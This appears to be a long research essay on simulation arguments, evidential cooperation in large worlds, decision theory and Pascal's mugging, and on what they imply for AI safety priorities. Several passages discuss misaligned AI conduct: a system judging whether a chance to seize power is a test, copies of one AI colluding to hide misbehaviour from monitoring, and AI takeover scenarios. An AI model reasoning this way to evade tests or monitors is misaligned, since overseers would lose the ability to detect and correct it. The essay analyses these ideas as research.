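For each real planet, long-term work has a value of *N* × *T* × *D*. Short-term work has a value of *E* on the real planet and *F* × *N* across all the simulated ones. The ratio is

long-term ÷ short-term = (*N* × *T* × *D*)/(*E* + *F* × *N*) = (*T* × *D*)/(*E*/*N* + *F*)

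Without simulations, *F* is zero. Tomasik suggests that *E*/*N* may be less than 10⁻³⁰, and with that figure long-term work is 10³¹ times as valuable as short-term work. With *F* at one in a million, *E*/*N* is too small to matter, and the ratio falls to

(10⁴ × 10⁻³)/10⁻⁶ = 10⁷

The possibility that we are in a simulation reduces the advantage of long-term work over short-term work by 24 orders of magnitude, but long-term work is still ten million times as valuable. A larger future no longer increases this advantage, because a civilisation with more computing power also runs more simulations of planets like ours.

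*F* is the key parameter, and nobody knows its value. Tomasik got one in a million by guessing that advanced civilisations devote a ten-thousandth of their computing, measured by the experience it contains, to ancestor simulations, and that 1 per cent of those simulations cover a period like ours. He thinks the first share could be anywhere from almost all computing to less than 10⁻¹⁵. The other estimates are almost as uncertain. If *T* were 1, meaning that future experience was no more intense or controllable than ours, and *F* were 1 per cent, the ratio would be 0.1 and short-term work would be better. If simulations usually continued into space settlement, planets at our stage would make up a tiny share of what they contain, so *F* would be close to zero and long-term work would regain most of its advantage.

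The calculation also depends on whether you count your copies' choices as your own. If you count only the effects of your own action, do not use SIA, and give a 1 per cent chance to *F* being practically zero, long-term work is about 10²⁹ times as valuable as short-term work, because you might be on a real Earth with a vast future. If you count the copies, the ratio stays near 10⁷, because in the worlds with many simulations your short-term work helps astronomical numbers of people. Tomasik accepts that the argument depends on counting the copies, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks that only the direct effects of an action matter.

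Tomasik compares replacing lawns with gravel, to prevent insect suffering now, with persuading people not to simulate suffering wildlife in the distant future. Much AI safety work could help both now and in the distant future. Preventing an AI system from killing everyone in the next few decades would protect the long-term future, but it would also save billions of people alive today, even if we are in a simulation, as long as the simulation lasts long enough. The possibility that we are in a simulation therefore strengthens the case for preventing near-term disasters over trying to influence what advanced AI will value in a million years. People who doubt that anyone can steer the distant future already prefer near-term work for simpler reasons.

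### Living for today

Robin Hanson argues that if our simulation may end soon, we should care less about the future and may have less reason to save for retirement. If it covers only a small area, distant people may not exist, so we may also have less reason to help poor people in Ethiopia.

Simulating one person takes far less computing power than simulating billions. But Tomasik points out that a simulator who creates only *you* is probably much rarer than one who simulates many people, including you. Bostrom thinks Hanson's points may be correct but are weak, and that other considerations partly cancel them. His advice for life in a simulation is to brush your teeth, get enough sleep and be kind to people and animals.

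The stakes are also a reason to ignore Hanson's advice. Giving to charity wastes some money if the recipients don't exist, but not giving leaves real people without help if they do. Even if there were a 25 per cent chance that we are simulated, and half of all simulations left out distant people, the expected value of the gift would fall by only about an eighth.

### Would anyone switch us off?

Greene warns that both running ancestor simulations and testing whether we are in one could lead the simulators to end our world. Programmers usually stop a program that uses too much memory, as our world might if we ran such simulations. The simulators could instead alter our world so that our simulations failed, but that would spoil their results if they are studying what would have happened in real history.

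Testing whether we live in a simulation is dangerous for a similar reason. A simple simulation might divide space into a grid, and physicists at the University of Washington have proposed looking for signs of one in the directions from which very energetic cosmic rays arrive. If they found a grid, people in the simulation would know something that people in the real world could never discover. Our history would then diverge from the real one, and researchers running the simulation to learn about real history might have no further use for it. Philosophical argument doesn't carry this risk, because real and simulated people can reach the same conclusions by it.

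Bostrom agrees that we should probably avoid any experiment that would give a clear answer. But he doubts that anyone can design one, because advanced simulators would not use such a crude grid and could fake the results. Following this advice would therefore change almost nothing we do. The advice not to run ancestor simulations would also change almost nothing, because nobody can run them yet. There is also already a strong moral reason not to run them, since an accurate simulation of human history would make conscious people live through its wars and famines.

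Extending Greene's worry to AI doesn't clearly favour either faster or slower development. Advanced AI needs enormous amounts of computing, which the simulators' computers would ultimately have to provide, and Bostrom suggests that simulators could stop civilisations from using too much. This could be a reason to slow AI down, but we don't know how much is too much, or whether the simulators would respond by ending our world or only by limiting our computers. If they want to find out how civilisations develop AI, they have presumably allowed for the computing this takes, and a long delay might bore them. Anyone who wants to slow AI down has better reasons that don't depend on guessing what simulators want.

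Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, brings together the scattered literature on these dangers, mainly to make further research easier. Saad expects future simulation technology both to create catastrophic risks and to provide ways of reducing them. A small amount of further research seems worthwhile, since so few people have looked for consequences that others may have missed. Tomasik reaches a similar conclusion about comparing short-term and long-term work. A little more study is therefore the only new action that these arguments support fairly well.

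### AI systems that suspect a simulation

Advanced AI systems may act on this reasoning themselves. Bostrom thinks that the possibility of being in a simulation could affect what a superintelligence chooses to do. An AI system has much better evidence than we do that its world might be simulated, because developers test such systems in artificial environments. Suppose a system sees a chance to seize power but believes that 99 out of 100 such chances are tests, and that it will be shut down if it fails one. It may decide to behave well, even if it has bad goals. But Vassar's joke about Napoleon applies here too. If the system values control of the real world more than 99 times as much as it wants to avoid being shut down, the gamble is worth taking. A system that learned to tell tests from reality would not need to gamble, so developers can't rely on its uncertainty to keep it safe.

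## Should acausal cooperation affect AI research priorities?

Acausal cooperation is the idea that agents who cannot affect each other can still cooperate if their choices are correlated, because each agent's choice is evidence about what the others choose. It concerns what to do, whereas people use anthropic arguments to decide what to believe about the world. Both involve a universe large enough to contain many agents like you, and uncertainty about which of them you are.

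The most developed proposal is evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the idea that we should compromise with the values of distant agents who reason as we do. Some of its supporters think this should change how we build AI. The reasoning is coherent, but the gains depend on correlations that nobody knows how to measure. Most of the AI work it favours is either worth doing for other reasons or too small an adjustment to change research priorities.

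### Playing against a near-copy

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, you and a near-copy of yourself sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each of you can pay 1 unit to give the other 10. If you both pay, you each gain 9, and if neither pays, you both get nothing. But whatever your near-copy does, you do better by 1 unit if you keep your money.

Causal decision theory counts only the effects of your choice. Your choice can't make your near-copy pay, so the theory tells you to keep your unit. She reasons the same way, and neither of you gains anything. Evidential decision theory also counts what your choice indicates about hers, and if you pay, she is probably paying too. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that both theories tell you to choose the act with the best distribution of outcomes, but the causal theorist first holds fixed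 everything outside your control.

Suppose she pays with probability *p* if you pay, and with probability *q* if you don't. Paying is then worth 10*p* − 1 to you and keeping your money is worth 10*q*, so on the evidential theory you should pay if

*p* − *q* > 0.1

The difference is close to 1 for an exact copy of you. It is close to zero for a stranger whose habits you know well, because you learn hardly anything new about their choice from yours.

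Many philosophers reject this reasoning. They often argue about Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in one box only if it expected you to leave a second box, containing $1,000, untouched. *On Functional Decision Theory* defends taking both boxes because you are certain to get $1,000 more than if you took only the first, but it grants that most people who take only the first leave with a million. The two sides disagree about whether a rational choice is one that makes the best of a fixed situation or one made by the people who end up rich.

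A standard objection to the evidential theory involves a gene that makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Choosing to smoke would then be bad news, but that would be a silly reason to give up smoking. Evidential theorists usually reply that you already know you want to smoke, so the choice itself adds no evidence. This is a good reply, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to cooperate acausally, because the more you know about yourself and the other agent, the less evidence your choice can add.

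### From twenty people to a universe

The founding paper on ECL, by the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, begins with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and can't confer. Anyone who cooperates gives each of the other 19 people $2, and anyone who defects gets $5. Each person gets $38 if everyone cooperates but only $5 if everyone defects. The letter says Hofstadter chose them because they think alike about problems like this. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if it raises the chance that each other person cooperates by more than 5/38, or about 0.13.

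Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, accepts that this has few consequences on Earth, where we usually have better evidence about other people than our own choices provide. We have no such evidence about agents beyond the reach of our telescopes. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The universe, or a multiverse, is so large that it contains many agents who think about such dilemmas much as we do.
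2. Some of them have goals that differ from ours.
3. Some of them care about what happens everywhere, including places they can never reach.
4. Agents sometimes have a chance to do a lot for other goals at little cost to their own.
5. If we take such chances, that is evidence that similar agents elsewhere take them too, and some of those agents can help our goals.

He imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with hardly any left. She can reduce it slightly further, a gain of 1 by her own standards, or build a happy society full of art and science, a gain of 100 by the standards of other agents. Far away, someone who cares mainly about art lives in a world that is already fascinating but full of misery, which she could easily relieve. Neither will ever learn that the other exists. If they reason alike and each helps to further the other's values, both get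 much more of what they want.

The third step excludes many agents. If an alien wants only ice cream for itself, we can do nothing for it from here. But an agent we help doesn't have to be able to help us. Suppose Alice can benefit only Bob, Bob can benefit only Carol, and Carol can benefit only Alice. If all three reason alike, Alice should help Bob, because doing so is evidence that Carol will help her.

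Oesterheld concludes that all cooperators should maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's goals to get the full benefit. A comment on *Acausal normalcy* goes further, arguing that if there is one best compromise for the whole universe, your own values are just one sample among countless others and should guide your actions very little.

However, agents who can't communicate may struggle to settle on the same compromise. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats this as a bargaining problem in which the parties are unsure of one another's values and circumstances. Even in a simple case, where a distant agent can pay $1 to give you $10 and you can send it any sum you like, it's unclear how much you should send to count as having cooperated. Supporters of ECL answer that everyone can make the same abstract choice, to commit to benefiting the other cooperators,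 and leave the details until later, but this helps only if the other agents also think of the choice in those terms.

Acausal trade usually means an exchange in which I do something for you *because* I predict, perhaps after simulating you, that you will do something for me. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is supposed to require less, only that our decisions are correlated. In practice the two may be hard to separate. If you notice that you and a distant agent are alike and act on it, you may have become different from an agent who hasn't noticed, so you need some reason to think the correlation survives your own reasoning about it.

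### Who do our choices correlate with?

With one near-copy, the test was whether your choice raised her chance of paying by more than 0.1. The test is different in a large universe because even tiny correlations add up. Your choice is also evidence about agents who share your values, and when they cooperate, your values lose what those agents give up.

Suppose there are a million other agents with your values and a million with different ones. Each cooperator gives up 1 unit for their own side and provides 10 for the other. If you cooperate, the chance of cooperating rises by 0.02 for each agent with your values and by 0.005 for each of the others. You should then expect 20,000 more cooperators on your own side, which loses your values 20,000 units, and 5,000 more on the other side, who provide 50,000, so cooperating is worth it. If the chance for the other side rose by only 0.001, they would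 provide just 10,000 units, and you would do better to pursue your own values.

The threshold of 0.1 therefore reappears, but now it applies to a ratio:

(correlation with agents who have other values) ÷ (correlation with agents who share yours) > 0.1

The answer stays the same if both correlations are a hundred times weaker. It also changes little if agents with other values vastly outnumber those with yours, because they then divide their help among more values.

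Critics mainly target this ratio. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that we should plausibly expect agents to be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, the ratio could easily fall below the threshold, and following ECL wouldn't change what you do. DiGiovanni applies the objection to humans and early AI systems, and thinks it probably holds for advanced superintelligences too.

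Jim Buhler, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, makes the same case at greater length, although he accepts that ECL is right in theory. He argues that for two agents' choices to be linked, they must share a decision theory, process evidence in similar ways, and have come across compatible evidence. Human reasoning is so unstable that a person might respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood or on who presented it. If her own reasoning can vary this much from day to day, a link between her choices and an alien's would be surprising. Buhler compares this to biology, where two animals that look and behave exactly alike usually share a recent ancestor and only rarely evolved that way separately. The agents linked to us would therefore mostly share our values, and those that didn't would have values we couldn't predict.

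One reply is that the argument for ECL is much the same whatever you value. Someone who wants to reduce suffering and someone who wants to create happy lives go through the same steps, so it isn't obvious why accepting the argument should be evidence about one and not the other. But whether a person acts on the argument also depends on things that shape their values, such as temperament, upbringing and the company they keep.

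One supporter guesses, with considerable uncertainty, that our choices are at least 10 per cent as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share ours. If the figure were exactly 10 per cent, we should help other values only when the same effort would do more than ten times as much good for them as for ours. Such opportunities may exist, but we would have to know what distant agents want in order to recognise them. Oesterheld, quoted by Buhler, concedes that it seems impractical to work out what ECL implies about abortion or the death penalty. He thinks we have at least weak evidence about more general values, from how evolution and culture tend to shape them.

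Nobody has measured the ratio, so the objection does not refute ECL, but it puts the burden of proof on people who want to change their plans because of ECL. DiGiovanni has since written that the criticism "basically holds up" but is not that important compared with other questions.

### What would change in AI research

Supporters have estimated what ECL would imply for AI if the correlations are strong enough, and their estimates are mostly modest. Like Riché's argument about aliens using our share of space, ECL implies that extinction from causes other than AI is slightly less bad, because it gives aliens' values some weight. The suggested reduction in the priority of preventing such extinction is less than half, compared with Riché's 84 per cent, because ECL gives no reason to care about alien values as much as our own. If our choices also correlate with those of misaligned AI systems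 elsewhere, then a takeover by such a system here is slightly less bad too. This second argument is weaker, because an AI's mind and situation probably differ from ours more than an alien's do. To the extent that both arguments work, they partly cancel when someone is choosing between preventing AI takeover and preventing extinction from other causes.

Acausal cooperation also gives you reason to care less about whether your own ideals or somebody else's win, provided both apply to the whole universe. This has little bearing on the rivalry between AI companies or between the United States and China, because those rivalries are mostly not about such ideals. You might also put more effort into preventing suffering, if more agents agree about what is bad than about what is good. To use invented numbers, if ten times as many agents share your idea of suffering as share your idea of a good future,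 but their choices correlate with yours only half as strongly, preventing suffering becomes five times as valuable.

The distinctive recommendation is to influence how future AI systems reason. They will know far more than we do about what other civilisations might want, and have far more resources to act on it. Even a system that doesn't share our values could be built to look for bargains with others whose values differ from its own. One estimate is that evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) makes it 1.5 to 10 times as valuable to ensure that a misaligned AI would treat alien civilisations well. Trying to influence AI systems in this way also counts as cooperating, because if we make a genuine effort, similar civilisations probably do too, and we gain from the ones that succeed.

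*Acausal safety*, a Manifund funding proposal from Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and Chi Nguyen, argues that this work can't be left to wiser successors. An AI that follows causal decision theory will want its successors to follow something similar, so greater intelligence may not correct an early bias. Most training in which several AI systems interact produces behaviour that fits the causal theory, and developers may not notice that they are choosing a decision theory. People who know little about the subject may then pick up their views from the AI systems they consult.

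This worry is reasonable if the decision theory that reasoners end up with depends on where they start. If they converge on the same theory regardless, early intervention achieves little. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* gives one reason not to count on convergence towards acausal theories. Even if such a theory does best by its own way of calculating expected value, agents who use it won't necessarily gather more resources and displace the rest.

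A more practical doubt is that researchers may not know which decision theory to teach. The field has many open problems, and at the present rate researchers are unlikely to solve them before AI systems have to make very consequential choices. Teaching a powerful system a half-finished theory could be worse than teaching it none. It seems safer to make AI systems good at philosophy in general and let them settle the question before they act on it. The Manifund team partly agrees, since it wants people and AI systems to reflect carefully before committing to any theory. In a later update, Nguyen reported that the team had concentrated on measuring and improving how well language models reason about questions that have no answer key, as is typical in philosophy. That work would be useful even if ECL turned out to be a mistake.

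Encouraging acausal cooperation may also conflict with safety. Developers sometimes use one AI system to monitor another. If the two are copies, they could in principle hide each other's misbehaviour without communicating, by the same reasoning that leads near-copies to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The Manifund proposal acknowledges that developers might train systems towards causal decision theory to make them easier to control, and suggests that they could do so only for particular systems. For the next few years, reliable monitoring seems more valuable than better cooperation with aliens.

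### Would a misaligned AI spare us?

Some people have hoped that acausal trade would protect us if alignment failed. They reason that sophisticated agents cooperate, so an AI that took over might leave humanity a few stars. Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, calls this a confusion. He argues that such an agent cooperates only when doing so affects what the other side does. Humans can't read an AI's mind well enough to launch it only if it would keep a bargain, so it gains nothing by keeping one. If we could check that an AI would honour a deal worth having, we could probably have built one that wanted to help us. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website for Soares's later book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also concludes that a superintelligence would have no reason to spend a substantial fraction of the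 universe on us.

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, asks for much less, a single planet. If humanity builds aligned AI in some worlds and settles a large part of the universe, it could run many convincing simulations of societies about to build advanced AI. Whenever a misaligned AI took over in one of them, the simulators would check whether it bound itself early on never to harm the humans on Earth. They would give it ten real planets if it did, and otherwise it could expect at best a server to run on.

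A misaligned AI in the real world would have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. Say it wants as many planets as possible and thinks there is a probability *s* that it is. Sparing us gains it ten planets if it is simulated and costs it one if it isn't, so it should spare us if

10*s* > 1 − *s*

which is true when *s* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The AI doesn't need an unusual decision theory for this. It only has to be unsure which agent it is, as in the simulation argument, and even a causal reasoner would take the deal. The humans who pay are the ones who need acausal reasons, or at least a strong sense of having made a promise. By the time they can run the simulations, they have survived, and nothing they do can affect the worlds where alignment failed.

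Soares raised three objections to a similar proposal in the comments on his own post. The first is that our success or failure may already be almost settled. If we are 75 lucky coin flips away from success, only about one in 4 × 10²² of the branches that start from here will survive, and even all their resources could hardly secure one star for the rest. Matolcsi answers that the survivors could come from any civilisation similar enough to ours to think of the same plan, not just from branches of our present, and that they can run more simulations if success is rare. The second objection is that survivors would have to guess what each of countless possible AI systems wanted. That is a difficulty for a trade at a distance, but simulators could look at the AI in their simulation. The third is that survivors might prefer to use the planets for themselves, which depends on their values. For someone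 who wants to maximise total happiness, giving up ten planets to save one is a bad deal. Matolcsi thinks plenty of people would make that trade anyway to save families like their own, and promises to do so if given the chance.

Matolcsi is more convincing on the narrow question of whether a tiny reward could be enough to motivate an AI, but it is much less clear that the offer would work. Leaving Earth habitable might slow the AI's expansion, and Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. That is far more than ten planets, so the simulators would have to offer more. The AI might also expect simulators with quite different wishes, or ignore the idea altogether. And an AI in a hurry to seize power could kill a great many people first, because a few planets would matter far less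 to it than the chance of losing the race.

Matolcsi presents the argument as a case against being more than 80 per cent sure that a misaligned AI would kill literally everyone. The argument hardly affects what to work on. Anyone who hopes for the trade has as much reason as before to work on alignment, because humanity would still lose control of everything else in a takeover that spared one planet, and the trade is believable only if civilisations like ours succeed at alignment reasonably often.

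In "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host", Bostrom suggests that there may be beings far more powerful than us, such as advanced alien civilisations, simulators or a god, whose preferences or agreements with one another amount to a set of norms. He calls these beings the cosmic host. We might then have both moral and prudential reasons to build superintelligence that respects those norms, and it could be arrogant to insist that human values prevail everywhere. Unlike ECL, this argument doesn't depend on our choices correlating with anyone's, because some members of the host might be able to reward or punish us directly. But nobody knows whether such norms exist or what they are. The most we could do now is avoid building AI systems that are unable to compromise, which ECL and ordinary prudence already favour.

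### A very small field

Few people work on any of this. In 2025 Manifund's applicants knew of nobody else working on the problem even close to full time. Their project received $80,050 through the site, all but $50 of it from four donations. One of the donors, Thomas Larsen, pointed out that Good Ventures, a major funder of AI safety, does not pay for such work. He also thought it somewhat likely that the team would make no progress, and was unsure whether progress would do good or harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni works, has done some research on ECL. Its *CLR Fundraiser 2025* set a target of $400,000 for the whole organisation.

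It can make sense for a handful of people to study acausal cooperation even if evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is probably wrong or useless. Moving a large share of AI safety funding towards it would need much better evidence.

### What could count as evidence

Acausal cooperation has no track record because, if distant agents return our generosity, by definition we will never see them do it. By contrast, Weinberg's argument about the cosmological constant could be compared with a measurement, and even Gott's formula could be tested on Broadway shows.

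Some of the premises can be tested indirectly. Hofstadter tried a game like the one with the letters on 20 friends and colleagues he had picked for their ability to reason. He had hoped they would all see the problem the same way, but 14 of them defected. This is weak evidence that even similar people, given the same argument, don't reliably make the same choice.

Language models allow better experiments because researchers can copy them as many times as they like. The Manifund team has built a benchmark that tests how well models understand decision theories and which ones they favour. The team also planned to train models on prisoner's dilemmas against themselves and see whether this changed their stated opinions about decision theory. A change would support the worry that developers can instil a decision theory by accident.

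A similar experiment could address DiGiovanni's objection. Researchers could give copies of a model different goals, present the same dilemma in many different wordings, and record which wordings make the copies cooperate. If a change of wording swayed copies with different goals almost as often as copies with the same goal, the ratio would be close to 1 for agents of that kind. If the ratio were well below 0.1, even nearly identical minds with different values would have little reason to compromise, and the case for compromising with aliens would be weaker still.

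## How should a decision maker weigh an argument that may be invalid?

Most anthropic arguments about AI include a step that some competent people reject, such as treating yourself as a random draw from all humans. Funders and governments have to make decisions before these disputes are settled. They can discount an argument for the chance that it fails, which works fairly well for probabilities but badly when the argument also raises the stakes. It is often more useful to ask whether accepting the argument would change any decision, and for AI it rarely would.

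### Discounting for error

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the argument's being sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

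If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. This correction matters even to someone who doubts it. If there were a 90 per cent chance that the report should be taken at face value, the estimate would still be about one in 10 million.

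The same formula brings down very high estimates. In the earlier example, the doomsday argument raises the probability that only 200 billion humans will ever live from 5 to 98 per cent. If you think the argument has a 10 per cent chance of being sound, and would go back to 5 per cent if it isn't, you get

0.1 × 98 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.3 per cent

| Chance that the argument is sound | Probability that only 200 billion humans will ever live |
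|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 28 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 52 per cent |

Each extra percentage point of confidence in the argument adds almost a full point to the result. The probability the argument itself gives hardly matters, since raising it from 98 to 99.9 per cent would raise the result only from 14.3 to 14.5 per cent.

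The answer depends mostly on the 10 per cent, which is a guess, but you can make it less arbitrary by splitting it into two parts. The doomsday shift occurs only if SSA is right and the reference class includes our remote descendants. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* distinguishes SSA with the widest reference class from SSA with the narrowest, under which you rule out only those worlds where nobody has your evidence. Somebody has your birth rank whether 200 billion or 200 trillion people ever live, so the narrowest class produces no shift. If you give SSA a 40 per cent chance of being right, and a wide class a 25 per cent chance of being right given SSA, you get 10 per cent. Someone who put both figures at 60 per cent would get 36 per cent, and therefore a 38 per cent probability of the smaller total. It is hard to show that either person is unreasonable.

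### What the record in physics can add

The error rate of published papers gives a minimum level of doubt about an argument. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the best ones. But retractions mostly reflect mistakes that experts recognise once someone points them out. Experts already understand how the doomsday argument works and still disagree about it, so it deserves far more doubt than a typical published paper.

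The record of anthropic predictions looks like a better guide, but it is very short. Suppose we count Weinberg's prediction of a small cosmological constant as a success and Hall and Nomura's prediction of the Higgs mass as a failure. Someone who began by thinking every success rate equally likely would then be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is between 9 and 91 per cent.

A longer record in cosmology would not help much either. SSA and SIA usually agree in cosmology, so a success for Weinberg supports both rules about equally, whereas the doomsday argument depends on where they differ. Results in physics can make us more or less willing to treat ourselves as typical members of a population we know exists, but they have little bearing on the choice between SSA and SIA.

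Leaving out selection effects can also be a mistake. Ord and colleagues describe the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth. The collider had been running for five years by the time Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that this argument ignored the anthropic shadow. The corrected risk was still tiny, so the correction gave no reason to switch the collider off. And if Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, the original argument did not have this flaw.

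Several independent arguments for a conclusion are less likely to all be wrong than a single argument is, but anthropic arguments are seldom independent. Gott's formula and the Carter-Leslie argument, for example, both treat our position in history as a random draw, so both fail if that assumption is wrong.

### Letting the largest future win

You can spread your credence over SSA, SIA and their rivals, work out an answer under each, and take a weighted average. This is sensible for probabilities, but when you average expected values, a theory you hardly believe can dominate the result.

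Suppose a funder must choose between two programmes. The first does 50 units of good for people alive now. The second does 1,000 units if 200 trillion people will live, and nothing if only 200 billion will. Under SSA, with all humans in the reference class, the doomsday shift cuts the chance of the larger population from 95 to 1.9 per cent, so the second programme is worth about 19 units and the first is better. Under SIA the chance stays at 95 per cent and the second programme is worth 950 units. A funder who is 95 per cent confident in SSA and 5 per cent confident in SIA expects about 65 units from the second programme, so she chooses it even though the first is better under SSA.

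If the large future and the programme's benefit are both a thousand times larger, the programme is still worth 19 units under SSA, because the probability of the large future falls as fast as the benefit grows. Under SIA the programme is worth 950,000 units, so a credence in SIA of one in 30,000 is enough to determine the decision.

Carlsmith notices the same pattern in decision theory. If you could acausally influence a vast universe, so much would be at stake that even a low credence in such influence might outweigh everything else. He adds that this depends on how you compare value across decision theories, so some ways of comparing it might avoid the conclusion. The funder can't avoid it this way, because SSA and SIA disagree only about probabilities and the units of good are the same under both.

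### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue of that name, an unarmed man stops Blaise Pascal and asks for his wallet. He claims to have magical powers and promises to repay Pascal in extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the man can and will do this at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the man offers 1,000 quadrillion. The expected return is therefore 100 happy days, so Pascal, who is committed to maximising expected value, hands over the wallet.

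Eliezer Yudkowsky invented the problem in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a mugger threatens to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 simulated people. With two arrows, the number would be 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. With three, it would be a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below, and the mugger's number has four. Even if hypotheses become less probable as they take longer to describe, a few symbols are enough to describe this number, so the stakes can grow far faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried that someone could rob an AI system this way if it calculated expected values literally.

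SSA and SIA give different results for the mugger's threat. If a vast number of people exist and only one of them decides the fate of the rest, then under SSA, with all of them in the reference class, you are extremely unlikely to be that one. This improbability cancels the size of the threat, just as the doomsday shift cancelled the size of the future. Under SIA, the odds that the mugger is telling the truth don't change, because one person is in your position either way, so the size of the threat still counts in full. SIA even makes the mugger's claim more probable if it is that countless copies of *you* exist.

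### Fanaticism and its limits

In this debate, "fanaticism" is the view that a big enough prize outweighs any certain benefit, however small the chance of winning. The case for it is stronger than the name suggests. Suppose you would always give up 1 per cent of your chance of success to make the prize a thousand times larger. If you start out certain to save one life and make 1,375 such trades, your chance of saving anyone falls to about one in a million. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last is better than saving one life for certain. To avoid this conclusion, you have to refuse a trade that looks just like those you accepted, or deny that a series of improvements leaves you better off.

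*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) describes several drawbacks of rejecting fanaticism. One is that we have to refuse attractive trades. Another is that our choices come to depend on remote events that we can't affect. For instance, someone might put a ceiling on value, so that extra good counts for less as the world's total approaches it. How big a gamble she should take to help people today could then depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt.

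The case for limits is also strong. Suppose you toss a coin until it lands heads, saving two lives if this takes one toss, four if it takes two, eight if it takes three, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds one life to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, although every prize is finite. Someone who maximises expected value would give up any prize she had won, however large, for another game. Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* shows that such "reckless" theories conflict with very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another, and that they rank the tiniest chance of an infinite payoff above any guaranteed finite payoff. This is especially awkward for users of SIA, who are already certain that the universe is infinite.

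Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that some objections to limits apply only to crude versions, and that the others are problems for fanatics too. Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) takes the middle position that rationality permits a range of attitudes and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism. A decision maker could also doubt their own calculations. In Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), which continues Bostrom's story, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his true expected utilities, and the two discuss how far this would protect him.

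Since every view has serious drawbacks, a funder who won't let a credence of one in 30,000 determine her budget is not clearly making a mistake. But she can't fully justify her cutoff, and she should expect other reasonable people to choose different ones.

Critics sometimes dismiss concern about AI as a case of Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a good answer for humanity's choices as a whole, though one donor may still have only a tiny chance of making the difference. It does not answer the charge against arguments that rely on astronomical numbers of copies or distant agents.

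### Asking what to do instead of what to believe

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) avoids choosing between SSA and SIA by looking for the best decision directly. Suppose the machine that creates observers in rooms now makes one person if a fair coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. It offers each person a coupon that pays £1 on tails. How much should they pay for it?

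The people are identical, so on tails either both buy or neither does. Let the price be *x* pounds. If each person cares about the total winnings of everyone in the rooms, the policy of buying is worth

½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 1.5*x*

so they should buy at any price below 67p. If they care about the average winnings per person, it is worth

½ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*

and they should stop at 50p. Both calculations use only the fair chance of the coin. The first group bets as though tails had a probability of 2/3, the SIA answer, and the second as though it had a probability of 1/2, the SSA answer, but they differ only in what they value.

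People who use anthropic probabilities can disagree about them and still make the same choice. This table shows the most each would pay.

| Probability of tails | Winnings you count | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 (SIA) | Only your own | 67p |
| 1/2 (SSA) | Everyone's, since all choose alike | 67p |
| 1/2 (SSA) | Only your own | 50p |
| 2/3 (SIA) | Everyone's, since all choose alike | 80p |

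At 60p, the people in the first two rows both buy, so you can't tell from their bets which rule they follow. The person in the last row counts the second buyer twice, once in the probability and once in the winnings. If everyone followed her policy at a price of 70p, they would lose 5p on average.

Armstrong applies the method to the Presumptuous Philosopher. A selfish philosopher should bet on the larger universe only at even odds. One who wants to maximise everyone's total winnings should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one, because if the larger universe is real, a trillion trillion philosophers like him will win the same bet. His bet then looks less presumptuous, since he can make it without being nearly certain about physics.

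To analyse the doomsday argument, Armstrong compares a coupon that pays £1 if humanity survives with one that pays £1 on an unrelated event of the same probability. Someone who cares about average welfare prefers the second, because a pound raises the average less in a larger population, and the population will be much larger if humanity survives. If both events have a probability of one half, and survival means 200 trillion people instead of 200 billion, the second coupon is worth about 500 times as much to her. She gives survival exactly the probability that ordinary evidence supports, even though her choice looks like a bet on doom. Someone who cares about total welfare values the two coupons equally, and so can ignore the doomsday argument's shift in probability when making decisions.

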